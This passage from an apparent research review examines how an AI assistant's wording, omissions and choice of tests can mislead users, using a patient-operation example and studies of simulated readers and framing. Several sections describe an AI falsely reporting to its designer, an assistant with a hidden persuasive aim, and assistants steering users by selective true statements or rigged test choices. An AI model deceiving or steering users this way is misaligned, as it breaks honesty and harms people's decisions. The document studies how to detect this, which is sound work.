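A reader's reported beliefs can also show whether she took in the information, which her choices alone may not. Suppose the patient reads upbeat texts and reports a 95% chance of success after a favourable scan and 70% after an unfavourable one. She accepts both times and averages −2. An adviser who knew her habits could work out the scan result from her report, choose correctly and average 2. Wu and colleagues call this 4-point gap optimisation loss, because she took in the difference between the results but didn't use it properly. Now suppose she reported 90% both times and still accepted. The adviser could then do no better than decline and get 0, so 2 of the 4 points would be belief loss, because she responds to the two results as if they were the same.

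### False reports and misplaced reliance

Cheng and colleagues took the structure of their decision from *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), which studies the damage an AI can do by lying. In that paper's main example, a treatment works for 40% of patients. Treating someone correctly is worth 1, treating someone wrongly is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0, so without the AI it is best to treat nobody.

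The person in charge, called the designer, gives the AI an additional patient attribute that divides the population into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients whom the treatment would help, the AI reports this, and the average payoff is 0.4. In the worst case, the AI has the same information but falsely reports that the treatment works for two-thirds of the larger group and none of the smaller one. The designer can't detect the lie because two-thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches the known success rate. The designer therefore treats everyone in the larger group, which helps nobody and gives an average payoff of −0.6.

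In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the designer responds perfectly rationally to a false report, whereas Cheng and colleagues study readers who respond imperfectly to true information from an AI. Fudenberg and Liang contribute a worst-case payoff, which measures how much someone risks by listening, and show that the designer can reduce this risk by giving the AI less information. An attribute that singles out just under a fifth of patients limits both the possible gain and the possible loss to about 0.2. If the designer weights the best and worst cases by the chance that the AI is misaligned, it is best to share the more informative attribute when that chance is below one-third, the less informative one when it is between one-third and one-half, and nothing when it is higher.

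*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies similar benchmarks to people deciding whether to follow an AI's recommendation. Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, leads to contradictions. In several studies where people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone, most of the lost performance came from accepting its mistakes, even though doing worse than the AI seems to show that people rely on it too little.

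They resolve this by measuring how often people follow the AI when it disagrees with their own answer, then calculating how well a rational person who followed it equally often could have done. A person can lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, which they call reliance loss, or by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. When they reanalysed an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, they found that participants relied on the AI too much but lost little by doing so. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

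The same method can separate a general push towards the operation from a failure to get the scan result across. Suppose that after reading upbeat texts, 90% of patients with favourable scans accept and so do 70% of those with unfavourable scans. Their average payoff is

0.5 × 0.9 × 4 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 8 = −1,

so the wording loss is 3. Overall, 80% of patients accept. If the same number had accepted but included everyone with a favourable scan, the average would have been −0.4. Accepting too often therefore accounts for 2.4 of the loss, and the remaining 0.6 arises because some of the wrong patients accepted. A calmer tone might fix most of this, but if the larger part had come from the wrong patients accepting, the assistant would need to explain the scan more clearly.

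### Comparing real readers with real non-readers

The realised value, Rₗ − R₀, compares an actual reader with an ideal person who hasn't read the text, but actual people also make mistakes without reading anything. Suppose an optimistic patient would accept the operation at 60%, for an expected payoff of −2. A gloomy text that makes her decline whatever the scan shows raises her payoff to 0. The realised value is 0 and the wording loss is 2, yet the text has left her 2 better off.

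Guo, Ustun and Hullman's work on explanations includes a measure of this improvement called behavioural value. It is the average payoff of people who receive an explanation minus the average payoff of people who don't, so it can be negative. Researchers can estimate it by assigning explanations at random.

Their reanalysis of a study on spotting fake hotel reviews shows how presentation can help people without informing them. Participants saw an AI's verdict on each review, sometimes with words highlighted to show what the verdict was based on. The highlighting raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by about 7 points, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap. Earlier work on reliance by Guo and colleagues suggests why. In the original study, participants accepted the AI's verdict more often when it came with random highlighting, and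 the AI was consistently more accurate than they were. Trusting the AI more therefore improved their answers, but it would presumably have made them worse if the AI had been less accurate than the participants.

In a study in which people judged whether product reviews were positive, the same analysis found that explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. People's unaided decisions already contained nearly all the useful information in the explanations, so the explanations could add little. A researcher can check for this before testing a text by recording what people choose without it.

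### How much of the loss comes from the wording

The difference R∗ − Rₗ includes losses from omissions and from the reader's own mistakes, as any comparison with the informed choice does, but Cheng and colleagues attribute all of it to rhetorical misalignment. If the assistant never mentions scan results, the patient always declines and Rₗ is 0. The formula then gives a wording loss of 2, the same as for gloomy wording, even though she responded sensibly to everything she read.

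Wu and colleagues separate these cases by also calculating the payoff a rational person would get using only what a particular chart shows. In their example, someone must decide each day whether to salt a car park. The payoff is −100 for failing to salt it when it freezes and −10 for salting it needlessly. The average forecast is always 5°C, but the uncertainty around it varies, and with it the chance of frost. A rational person who knows only the overall chance of frost gets an average payoff of −7.96. One who also sees the uncertainty gets −5.69, so the information is worth 2.27. A chart that shows only the average temperature provides none of this gain, however well people read it.

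For the patient, the corresponding figure is the payoff of a rational reader who has only the text. If the assistant never mentions scans, this payoff is 0, so the entire loss of 2 comes from the omission. If the assistant reports the scan accurately in upbeat language, a rational reader could still get 2, and the entire loss of 4 comes from how the patient responds.

Even that response may not be the fault of the wording. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers should call a poor choice biased only if the person had enough information to work out the best one. A patient who reads only that her scan is "favourable", not that this means an 80% chance of success, has not reasoned badly if she declines. Only 10 of 39 studies that reported flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions met this standard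 in at least one experimental condition.

Hullman and colleagues also list four points at which a person who understands the task can fall short of the rational choice. The patient could misread the text, update her belief by too much or too little, or reach the right belief and then act against it, perhaps because she is tired. Wording could contribute to any of these three errors. The fourth is a wrong belief she holds before she reads anything. If she starts out thinking the operation is only 40% likely to work, a favourable scan raises her estimate to 64% when she applies Bayes' rule correctly, just short of the two-thirds she needs to accept. She will decline after either result and lose 2 on average, even if the assistant describes the scan neutrally.

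## Changing the wording while the facts stay the same

Comparing a text with a neutral restatement isolates the effect of its wording only if the restatement keeps the facts. This can be hard because a phrase such as "strongly suggests" both adds emphasis and reports how good the evidence is, so removing the emphasis can remove a fact.

Cheng and colleagues automated this comparison. Language models write the neutral restatements and take the place of the readers, which makes it practical to run the test on hundreds of cases.

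### One set of claims, many wordings

The test uses 363 questions from the US Medical Licensing Examination. For each question, Gemini-2.5-Pro writes a thorough analysis. Cheng and colleagues split the analysis into atomic claims, each a single fact such as one risk factor, and have language models rewrite every claim in a neutral, uniform style. Eight models then present the same pool of claims in their own words, so their analyses should differ only in wording.

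For the patient, the pool might contain the claims that her scan is favourable, that the operation works for 80% of patients with this result, and that a failed operation would leave her worse off than she is now. One model might begin with the 80% who do well and another with the 20% who don't.

Two simulated readers then answer each exam question with the help of each analysis. A simulated reader is a language model prompted to decide as a person would, and both readers here use DeepSeek-V3.1. Cheng and colleagues tell the first, which they call rational, to follow Bayes' rule by starting from how common each condition is, updating on the symptoms and test results, and weighting the analysis by its reliability. They tell the second, which they call behavioural, that it has six common biases, including loss aversion, overconfidence and anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the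 first information it receives.

A right or wrong answer replaces the payoffs in the formula for wording loss. The gap between the readers is the percentage of questions that only the rational reader gets right minus the percentage that only the behavioural reader gets right. If a model's wording triggers biases that lead to mistakes, the gap should be positive.

| Model that wrote the analysis | Rational reader's accuracy, same claims | Gap, same claims | Gap, model's own content |
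|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.3% | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 93.6% | −0.3 | 1.4 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.2% | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.1% | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.1% | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Tülu-3-8B (SFT) | 76.8% | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Tülu-3-8B (DPO) | 74.9% | 3.0 | 4.1 |

With the claims fixed, the gaps for the larger models are tiny. GPT-5.1's gap of 0.6 points means that only the rational reader got about three questions right, and only the behavioural reader got one right. Gemini-2.5-Pro's gap of −0.3 is a difference of one question in the behavioural reader's favour. For Llama-3.1-8B, the split was about 33 to 10. If each of those questions had been equally likely to favour either reader, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

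In the last column, the models received no list of claims and wrote whatever analysis they liked. The gap grew for six of the eight models, including GPT-5.1, where the split was about 16 questions to 5. GPT-5.1 also chose which facts to include in this condition, so the extra 2.4 points can't be attributed solely to harm from its unrestricted wording.

Some of the sample analyses that Cheng and colleagues print differ considerably in content. In one question, a boy comes home from summer camp with a fever, a sore throat and itchy eyes, and the possible answers are five viruses. Llama-3.1-8B's analysis concludes that he has "viral pharyngitis", a sore throat caused by an unspecified virus, while the DPO version of Tülu names adenovirus. The first analysis gives a reader less help in choosing among the five viruses, however it is phrased.

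### Mixed results from post-training

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which usually follows, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred. DPO might encourage persuasive wording, since people may prefer answers that sound convincing. Cheng and colleagues measured the gap for several versions of four models. The "Instruct" version is the assistant the developer released.

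| Model | Instruct | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.6 | 7.7 | 0.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 6.4 | 10.5 | 5.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 2.3 | 3.9 | 5.5 |

The gap is smaller after DPO than after SFT in three of the models and larger in the fourth, so these results don't support the worry about preference training, but they don't refute it either. The 8B models also appear in the earlier table, where the gap is 3.3 after SFT and 4.1 after DPO. Which version has the larger gap therefore depends on the set of results, and differences of about a point are probably noise. The drop from 7.7 to 0.8 in the 70B model is harder to dismiss, but the gap grew in the larger OLMo model.

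### Neutral rewrites that change the facts

These comparisons with fixed claims depend on the neutral rewrites keeping the content of the original claims, but several of the example rewrites that Cheng and colleagues give change that content.

| Original | Neutral rewrite | Change in content |
|---|---|---|
| a "perfect match" for Gilbert syndrome | "consistent with" it | drops how strongly the findings support the diagnosis |
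| "highly suggestive" of cystic fibrosis | "consistent with" it | drops the same information |
| "pathognomonic" for ALS, a disease of the motor nerves | "characteristic" of it | drops the claim that this finding is enough to establish the diagnosis |
| adenovirus outbreaks in places "like summer camps" | outbreaks in "congregate settings" | makes the link to a patient just back from camp less direct |
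| lack of concern "suggests denial" | may indicate "body image distortion or denial" | adds a second explanation and weakens the first |

A finding can be consistent with a disease without making it much more likely. A cough is consistent with lung cancer, but most people with a cough don't have it. The rewrites replace both "perfect match" and "highly suggestive" with "consistent with", so a reader no longer learns how strong the evidence is, which they need to know to apply Bayes' rule.

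The patient's decision shows how this could mislead a researcher. Suppose the assistant writes that her scan "strongly suggests" the operation will work, and she correctly takes this to mean an 80% chance and accepts. The neutral restatement describes the scan as "consistent with" success, which she takes to mean evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 instead of 8/3. Her odds rise from 1.5 to 1.8, a probability of 64%, and she declines. The original wording was accurate, and the restatement left her worse off by 4, but a researcher who trusted the restatement would conclude that the assistant's rhetoric had talked her into an operation.

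Sometimes the stronger wording overstates the evidence, and a milder phrase corrects it. "Perfect match" may well have been too strong for the patient with suspected Gilbert syndrome, but nobody can tell from the phrase alone. The rewriter has to know how strong the evidence is and state that, preferably as a number.

Every model in the fixed-claims experiment started from the same softened claims, so the softening did not obviously favour any of them, but it made their medical knowledge matter more. Given a case described as "consistent with" Gilbert syndrome, a capable model can infer that nothing else fits as well and write that this is the likely diagnosis. A weaker model may repeat the vague phrase or strengthen the wrong claim, and the result would be counted as a difference in wording.

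The rational reader's scores suggest that something like this happened. A perfectly rational reader should do equally well with any presentation of the same facts, yet this reader's accuracy ranged from 74.9% with one model's analyses to 93.6% with another's. That difference of almost 19 points is about three times the largest gap between the two readers. Either the models dropped, distorted or added claims when they presented the pool, or the supposedly rational reader was sensitive to wording. Cheng and colleagues standardised the claims that the models received, but the finished analyses may still have contained different facts.

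### The missing neutral baseline

A biased reader will make some mistakes even with a perfectly neutral text. To find the effect of a model's wording, a researcher therefore has to subtract the gap that remains after the neutral restatement:

effect of wording = gap after the model's text − gap after the neutral restatement.

Cheng and colleagues describe this comparison in their design but report gaps only for the models' own texts. If the behavioural reader already trailed the rational one by 4 points when both read the plain list of claims, Llama-3.1-8B's wording would account for 2.4 points of its 6.4-point gap. GPT-5.1's gap is only 0.6 points, so the claims can appear in a form that lets the behavioural reader do almost as well as the rational one. But if GPT-5.1 managed this by stating the answer more clearly, it added information, and its result can't be used as the neutral baseline.

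The simulated gap also differs from the formal wording loss because the simulated rational reader has only the exam question, the analysis and DeepSeek-V3.1's own medical knowledge, not everything the model knows. The gap therefore misses omissions and false claims. If the assistant never mentions the patient's scan, both readers decline and the gap is zero, although the formal loss is 2.

Another complication is that DeepSeek may be able to answer many of the questions from its own knowledge, without any analysis. Recording both readers' answers before they see the text would show how often this happens.

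### Two prompts, one model

The rational and behavioural readers are both DeepSeek-V3.1 with different instructions, so the gap between them partly measures how the model acts out a description of bias. The behavioural prompt even tells the model that the analysis's recommendation heavily anchors its decision. A person reading the assistant's answer gets no such instruction, and the researcher wants to find out whether the wording anchors them.

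Cheng and colleagues tested the readers on 60 simplified yes-or-no medical decisions. Each decision had one neutral wording and six others, each written to provoke a different bias. A language model then judged whether the reader's reasoning showed the intended bias.

| Wording | Behavioural reader shows the bias | Rational reader shows the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 91% | 87% |
| Written to provoke anchoring | 93% | 85% |
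| Written to provoke loss aversion | 92% | 79% |
| Written to provoke overconfidence | 93% | 69% |

Wording does not seem to be what made the behavioural reader biased, because its rate of bias was already 91% after a neutral text and never rose above 94% for any of the six biases. Cheng and colleagues point out that the two readers differ more under slanted wording, but this is almost entirely because the rational reader showed less bias there, perhaps because the slant was easy to spot. With neutral wording, the readers were only 4 points apart, and their average confidence was 93% and 92%.

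The behavioural reader therefore seems to display the biases in its prompt regardless of what it reads. This suggests another explanation for the larger gaps with small models. Their analyses may be less clear, which makes a reader instructed to be biased more likely to make mistakes.

The results from real participants can't settle the matter, because each rate of harmful flips is based on only a handful of answers. When models chose their own content, the simulated gap for Llama-3.1-8B was about twice that for GPT-5.1, while the rates of harmful flips among people were nearly the same, at 2.7% and 2.4%. Cheng and colleagues recommend using simulations to screen texts, with people still needed for the evaluation itself.

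### Whether models respond to framing as people do

A better simulated reader would respond to wording as people do, in the same direction and by roughly the same amount, without instructions to be biased. Models learn from human writing, so they might have picked up human framing effects.

Many do show such effects. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used variations on a problem from Tversky and Kahneman, in which an outbreak threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. People tend to prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved, and the gamble when they read about deaths. All six models shifted in the same direction, choosing the certain option less often when the outcomes were worded as losses.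 The drop ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick.

With a spread that wide, how manipulative a text appears depends largely on the choice of model. Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the scenarios to 198 students, whose choices differed by 19 points between the gain and loss wordings when they had read little or no extra information. That figure is a poor target for calibrating a model, because the students always saw the two wordings with different topics and in the same order.

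Sensitivity to wording also depends on the type of model. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared a range of models with a human baseline. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were less sensitive to framing and tended to choose the option with the highest expected payoff. Conversational models were more sensitive and sometimes behaved more like people, but no model fully matched them. A researcher who used a reasoning model to stand in for the ordinary reader might therefore miss wording that would sway a patient.

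In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) found framing effects even in two models that reason at length, but the effects varied by scenario. In a scenario about a championship match, the five models overall chose the riskiest tactic 86% of the time in the loss version and 1% in the gain version. In a scenario about a career change, they were more cautious in the loss version. When Payne gave two of the models the choice in purely mathematical form, the framing effect disappeared.

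Payne's sports scenario is weak evidence about wording, however, because its two versions describe different situations. In the gain version, the match is tied with two minutes left, and in the loss version, the team is 15 points behind. A coach who wants to win has good reason to gamble when 15 points behind, even if the tactics have the same expected effect on the score.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, controlled the facts more carefully. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, and gave the probability either as the chance of a good outcome or as the chance of not getting it. Across seven models, switching between the two wordings changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases. Almost all of these were changes between a definite answer and "uncertain", and only 0.6% of cases went from yes to no or the reverse.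 How often the recommendation changed again varied widely by model, from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini.

If a simulated patient can only accept or decline, a text that moves her from "yes" to "not sure" may show up in the data as no change or as a complete reversal. Simulated readers, like human ones, therefore need answer options between accepting and declining.

Comparing a model's predictions with individual people's choices is more informative than comparing averages. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), 1,648 people made decisions through a chatbot, and language models tried to predict each person's choice from demographic details and the earlier conversation. The predictions reproduced the overall biases, including their increase when the conversation was mentally demanding. Accuracy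 for individuals was mixed across the six decision problems. The GPT-4 family matched people better than the newer GPT-5, so a more capable model does not necessarily simulate readers more realistically.

Some of the decision problems also changed more than the wording. In one, some people saw a restaurant's distance in miles and others saw it in minutes. In another, only some people read about the environmental benefits of public transport. A model that predicts these choices well may be predicting how people respond to new information.

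### Predicting how far beliefs will move

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conversations with an assistant rather than choices about outbreaks or restaurants. In the study, 1,035 people talked with GPT-4o about everyday problems, and in some conversations the assistant had a hidden aim. Participants rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four models then predicted the second rating from the conversation and the first rating.

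The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46. DeepSeek-V3.1, the model behind Cheng and colleagues' readers, had the lowest correlation, 0.38, when it had no other information about the person. Its predictions were almost exactly right on average, but its root-mean-square error for individuals was about 21 points. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so assuming that everybody changed by the average amount would have been nearly as accurate.

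Programs that look for manipulative language did worse. Shen and colleagues applied several existing detection methods to the same conversations. Except for a general rating of persuasiveness, the scores had almost no relation to how far people's beliefs moved.

Simulated readers can also be persuaded by mere repetition, which shouldn't persuade anyone. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had a program argue by repeating that a proposition was true, or that it was false. Readers simulated just by prompting a language model changed their beliefs more after this repetition than after real arguments from GPT-5. In one case, the reader's belief went from 3% to 92% after the repetition but hardly changed after the arguments.

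This kind of weakness can reverse a ranking of texts. When Moore and colleagues compared six persuaders, the program that only repeated itself came first with one prompted reader and second with another. It came last with a reader they designed, which tracks a set of connected beliefs and updates each by a fixed rule. If developers trained an assistant to avoid whatever moved a prompted reader, it might learn to avoid repetition but not more effective rhetoric.

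Moore and colleagues' reader is also promising because it separates some things that a prompt mixes together. It splits each message into claims, then scores each claim for how far it supports the persuader's side and how much it appeals to logic, emotion and authority. In principle, a researcher could hold the support scores fixed and vary only the appeals.

The evidence that this reader resembles people is still limited. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, scored its conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real conversations and about 64 for those of the prompted readers. But when Moore and colleagues tested how well each reader reproduced the beliefs of people who started from similar positions, the average errors were nearly the same, at 0.143 for their reader and 0.145 for each of the other two. They describe this test, which covered a single proposition, as a pilot.

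### More facts or better phrasing

Research on AI persuasion has studied what makes a text influential by varying what real people read, without simulated readers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a study of how models explain their predictions, groups the features that make a message persuasive into content, structure and style. According to the paper, it is hard to write texts that differ only in how persuasive they are. Style is also hard to measure afterwards. Topic models, which group texts by shared themes, capture content but struggle with structure and style, according to *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026).

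So far, content seems to explain a large part of the influence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned models one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values, or a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than the basic instruction. Changes that made models more persuasive also tended to increase the number of checkable factual claims they made.

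*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a similar pattern. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the AI was limited in how much it could write, it made about 12 and was no longer more persuasive than human experts. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

These results don't show how large the effect of wording is, because nobody held the claims constant while changing the style. The limit on output also made the AI's messages shorter, and length may impress readers even if they don't take in the extra facts. A claim that can be checked may be false. Still, if persuasion comes mostly from the quantity of facts, a neutral restatement will keep most of a persuasive text's influence, and the measured effect of wording may be small even for a text that changes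 many minds.

The strategies that change people's opinions may differ from those that change their choices. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), telling models to use information increased their effect on attitudes but not on behaviour, and the strategies that changed attitudes most were not reliably the ones that changed behaviour. The patient's decision is behaviour, so some feature of her assistant's wording might steer her without showing up in a survey of attitudes.

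Another way to study the effect of wording is to start with human writing and see what an AI adds. In an experiment in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 7,996 readers saw paragraphs that people had written alone or with AI help, sorted by how much the AI had distorted the writer's opinion. An AI advantage among the paragraphs with little distortion would be harder to explain by a change of message. But the AI could still have added facts that support the same opinion, so researchers would still need to compare the paragraphs claim by claim.

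### Checking a neutral restatement

A restatement should contain every claim in the original and no others, so checkers need to look for both missing and added claims. Checking only for missing claims would miss the "body image distortion" that one of Cheng and colleagues' rewrites introduced. Zhang and colleagues had two people examine every scenario for changes in the decision, facts, consequences and probabilities, and for any extra evaluative language. They revised and rechecked the scenarios that failed. The same procedure would work for an assistant's answer, provided the checkers see the finished texts and not just the lists of claims behind them.

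Numbers need the same care as words. "200 people are saved" might mean that at least 200 survive, whereas "400 people will die" is less open to that hopeful reading. Payne cites work by David Mandel in which the classic framing effect largely disappears once researchers account for how people interpret such quantities. Even a plain probability can favor one outcome. Zhang and colleagues treated comparisons with their "neutral" version as secondary because it gave the chance of the good outcome. A more balanced sentence for the patient would be "Of 100 patients with this scan result, the operation works for 80 and fails for 20."

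The restatement must also express the level of confidence that the evidence supports. Someone who understands the scan should work out what that level is and check the restatement against it. It isn't enough to adjust the wording until ordinary readers say both versions convey the same probability. If the assistant's tone has inflated the patient's estimate to 91%, a restatement adjusted to produce 91% as well would hide the distortion the researcher wants to measure. If the original overstated the evidence, the researcher should record that as a false claim, separately from the effect of tone.

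One restatement is not enough, because its wording also has an effect. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, paraphrases with the same numbers and the same frame changed the size of a model's framing effect by as much as 50 points when the model had no other information. Suppose 50% of patients accept after reading the assistant's answer, and 66%, 72% and 78% accept after reading three independent restatements. The assistant's wording has lowered acceptance by about 22 points on average, and by at least 16 whichever restatement is used. If the restatements had instead produced 45%, 60% and 75%, the original would fall within the range of the supposedly neutral texts, and the researcher could not tell whether its wording raised or lowered acceptance. Different people or models should write the restatements, since a single model may hedge every claim in the same way.

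Simulated readers can then screen a large number of texts, as long as people read some of them too. The researcher should choose some of this subsample at random, because checking only the texts flagged in the simulation would not reveal the ones it missed. For each text in the subsample, people should be randomly assigned to read either the original or a restatement, and the simulated readers should read both. If gloomy wording lowers acceptance by 20 points among simulated readers but by 5 among people, the simulated figures for the remaining texts need correcting. If the simulated results don't show which texts affect people more, they are no use for screening.

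## Handling true statements selected to mislead

A selective truth is a text that contains only true statements but misleads by what it omits. Dividing a text into honest content and rhetoric misses these omissions, because a neutral restatement of the text leaves out the same information.

Checking facts won't catch a message that misleads through a selection of true statements. *RCMN* (2026), a study of influential public discourse, found that most misleading cases involved unsupported inference, exaggeration, omission, false context or misattribution rather than fabrication. The five AI models tested on these cases were better at working out what a reader would probably conclude than at identifying how the message misled.

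### One favourable result out of two

In a variant of this example, the patient has had two tests instead of one scan. Each test is favourable with probability 0.8 if the operation will work and 0.4 if it won't, and the tests' errors are unrelated. The assistant has both results but mentions only one, choosing a favourable result whenever there is one.

A favourable result doubles the patient's odds (0.8/0.4), and an unfavourable one divides them by three (0.2/0.6). She starts at odds of 1.5, a probability of 60%. If one result is favourable and the other unfavourable, her odds should fall to 1.5 × 2 ÷ 3 = 1, a probability of 50%. But if she takes the reported favourable result as the only evidence, her odds rise to 3, a probability of 75%.

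A reader who knows the assistant's selection rule realises that she would hear about a favourable result unless both tests were unfavourable. The chance of hearing one is 96% if the operation will work (1 − 0.2²) and 64% if it won't (1 − 0.6²). Hearing one therefore multiplies her odds that it will work by only 1.5, which raises her probability to about 69%.

| Test results | How often | Chance of success given both results | Trusting reader's belief | Belief of a reader who knows the rule | Expected payoff from accepting |
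|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both favourable | 44.8% | 86% | 75% | 69% | +5.71 |
| One of each | 38.4% | 50% | 75% | 69% | −5.00 |
| Both unfavourable | 16.8% | 14% | 33% | 14% | −15.71 |

With mixed results, the trusting reader and the one who knows the rule both accept, because 75% and 69% are both above the threshold of two-thirds. Someone who saw both results would decline. The average payoffs are:

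- 0 with no text, because she declines
- 0.64 with the selective text, because she accepts in the first two rows
- 2.56 with full disclosure, because she accepts only in the first

On average, the selective text leaves her 0.64 better off than no text and 1.92 worse off than full disclosure, so whether it helps or harms her depends on which of the two it is compared with. The average gain over no text is also unevenly distributed. Patients with two favourable results get an operation they should have, while those with mixed results each end up 5 worse off than if they had read nothing.

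As with the unmentioned scan, the formula for wording loss would count the whole 1.92 as rhetoric. A researcher can measure the loss from the omission separately by adding a third text, a neutral restatement that includes the missing facts, and comparing it with the ordinary restatement. But to write this third text, the researcher has to know what information the assistant had.

Knowing the selection rule would help a patient with slightly different utilities, though it doesn't help this one. If a failed operation had a utility of −25 instead of −20, the patient should accept only if the chance of success is above 71%. A trusting reader would believe the chance is 75%, accept, and average −0.64, which is worse than having no text. A reader who knows the rule would put the chance at 69%, decline, and get 0.

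### When the omission gives itself away

Economists have shown that selective truth can completely fail to mislead readers if they are suspicious enough. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie but can be vague. If the label says "at least six apples", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the exact number, even if no law requires it. Economists call this unravelling.

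Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it. If buyers can tell when he is withholding something, they assume the worst about it, so he discloses everything.

A patient who knew that the assistant had two results and could easily have reported both would likewise infer, on hearing only one favourable result, that the other was unfavourable. She would lower her belief to 50% and decline. To get her to accept, the assistant would have to report both results whenever both were favourable. If it didn't report two favourable results, she would know that at least one was unfavourable, so she would get the full 2.56.

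This argument assumes that readers know a great deal. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and they can check any statement afterwards at no cost. Milgrom points out that his buyers can, in effect, verify the claim "I have reported everything I know." A patient usually can't verify that claim, because she doesn't know which tests the assistant has seen. Suppose 60% of patients like her have had only one test, and the assistant reports every favourable result and no unfavourable ones. A patient who hears about a single favourable result can't tell whether there was a second test. Using Bayes' rule, she estimates her chance at about 68% and accepts, even if the assistant is hiding an unfavourable result that would lower her estimate to 50%.

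The patient also has to know whether the assistant favours the operation, because otherwise she can't tell whether the missing result is likely to be good or bad news. Everyone understands that a salesman on commission wants to sell, but a patient may have no idea what her assistant favours.

Unravelling also requires that full disclosure be easy. Grossman notes that a doctor could hardly explain his research on ulcers to a patient without giving her years of medical training. Milgrom models this difficulty by assuming that the buyer can absorb only some of the data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports as many of the most favourable facts as the buyer can absorb, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If the patient can absorb only one of two results, the salesman's strategy is the same as the assistant's selection rule. She is as suspicious as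 she should be, believes 69%, and still accepts when the results are mixed.

### Choosing which test to run

Readers can be steered even when they see every result and know the sender's motives. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both believe that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but must report the full outcome, and the judge knows how the investigation was designed.

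The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's best design for an investigation always incriminates a guilty defendant and also incriminates an innocent one three times in seven. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, whereas a perfectly accurate investigation would have led to convictions for only 30%.

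An assistant that wanted the patient to accept could do something similar. It could recommend a test that is always favourable if the operation will work and favourable three-quarters of the time if it won't. Out of 100 patients, 60 would get a correct favourable result and 30 a misleading one. A favourable result would mean a 60/90 chance of success, exactly her threshold. If she accepts when indifferent, as Kamenica and Gentzkow assume, she has the operation 90% of the time. Her average payoff is

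0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 0,

the same as if she had never consulted the assistant. A perfectly accurate test would have been worth 6 to her.

When an assistant steers a user through its choice of which test to recommend, the steering can't be detected from the text alone. The assistant has reported everything it had, so even comparing the user's choice with the informed choice shows no loss. To detect the steering, a researcher would have to compare the recommended test with others the assistant could have recommended. The same problem arises when an assistant searches the web before answering, because its search terms determine which facts it finds.

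Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the reader knows how the sender designed the test, shares the sender's initial beliefs and sees the true result. Most patients know far less about a test, and someone who overestimated its accuracy could end up worse off than with no test. The model also requires a complete list of possible states of the world. Making one is easy when an operation either works or fails, but a contributor to a LessWrong forum discussion titled *Bayesian persuasion* expected it to be practically impossible in most cases.

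### Supplying an interpretation

An assistant that discloses both test results can still steer the patient by telling her what they mean. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies persuaders who interpret facts their audience already has. The paper assumes that people find an interpretation more convincing when, given their prior beliefs, it makes the known facts more likely.

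Say the patient's first test was favourable and her second unfavourable. If both tests work as described above, the probability of that pair of results is

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.192.

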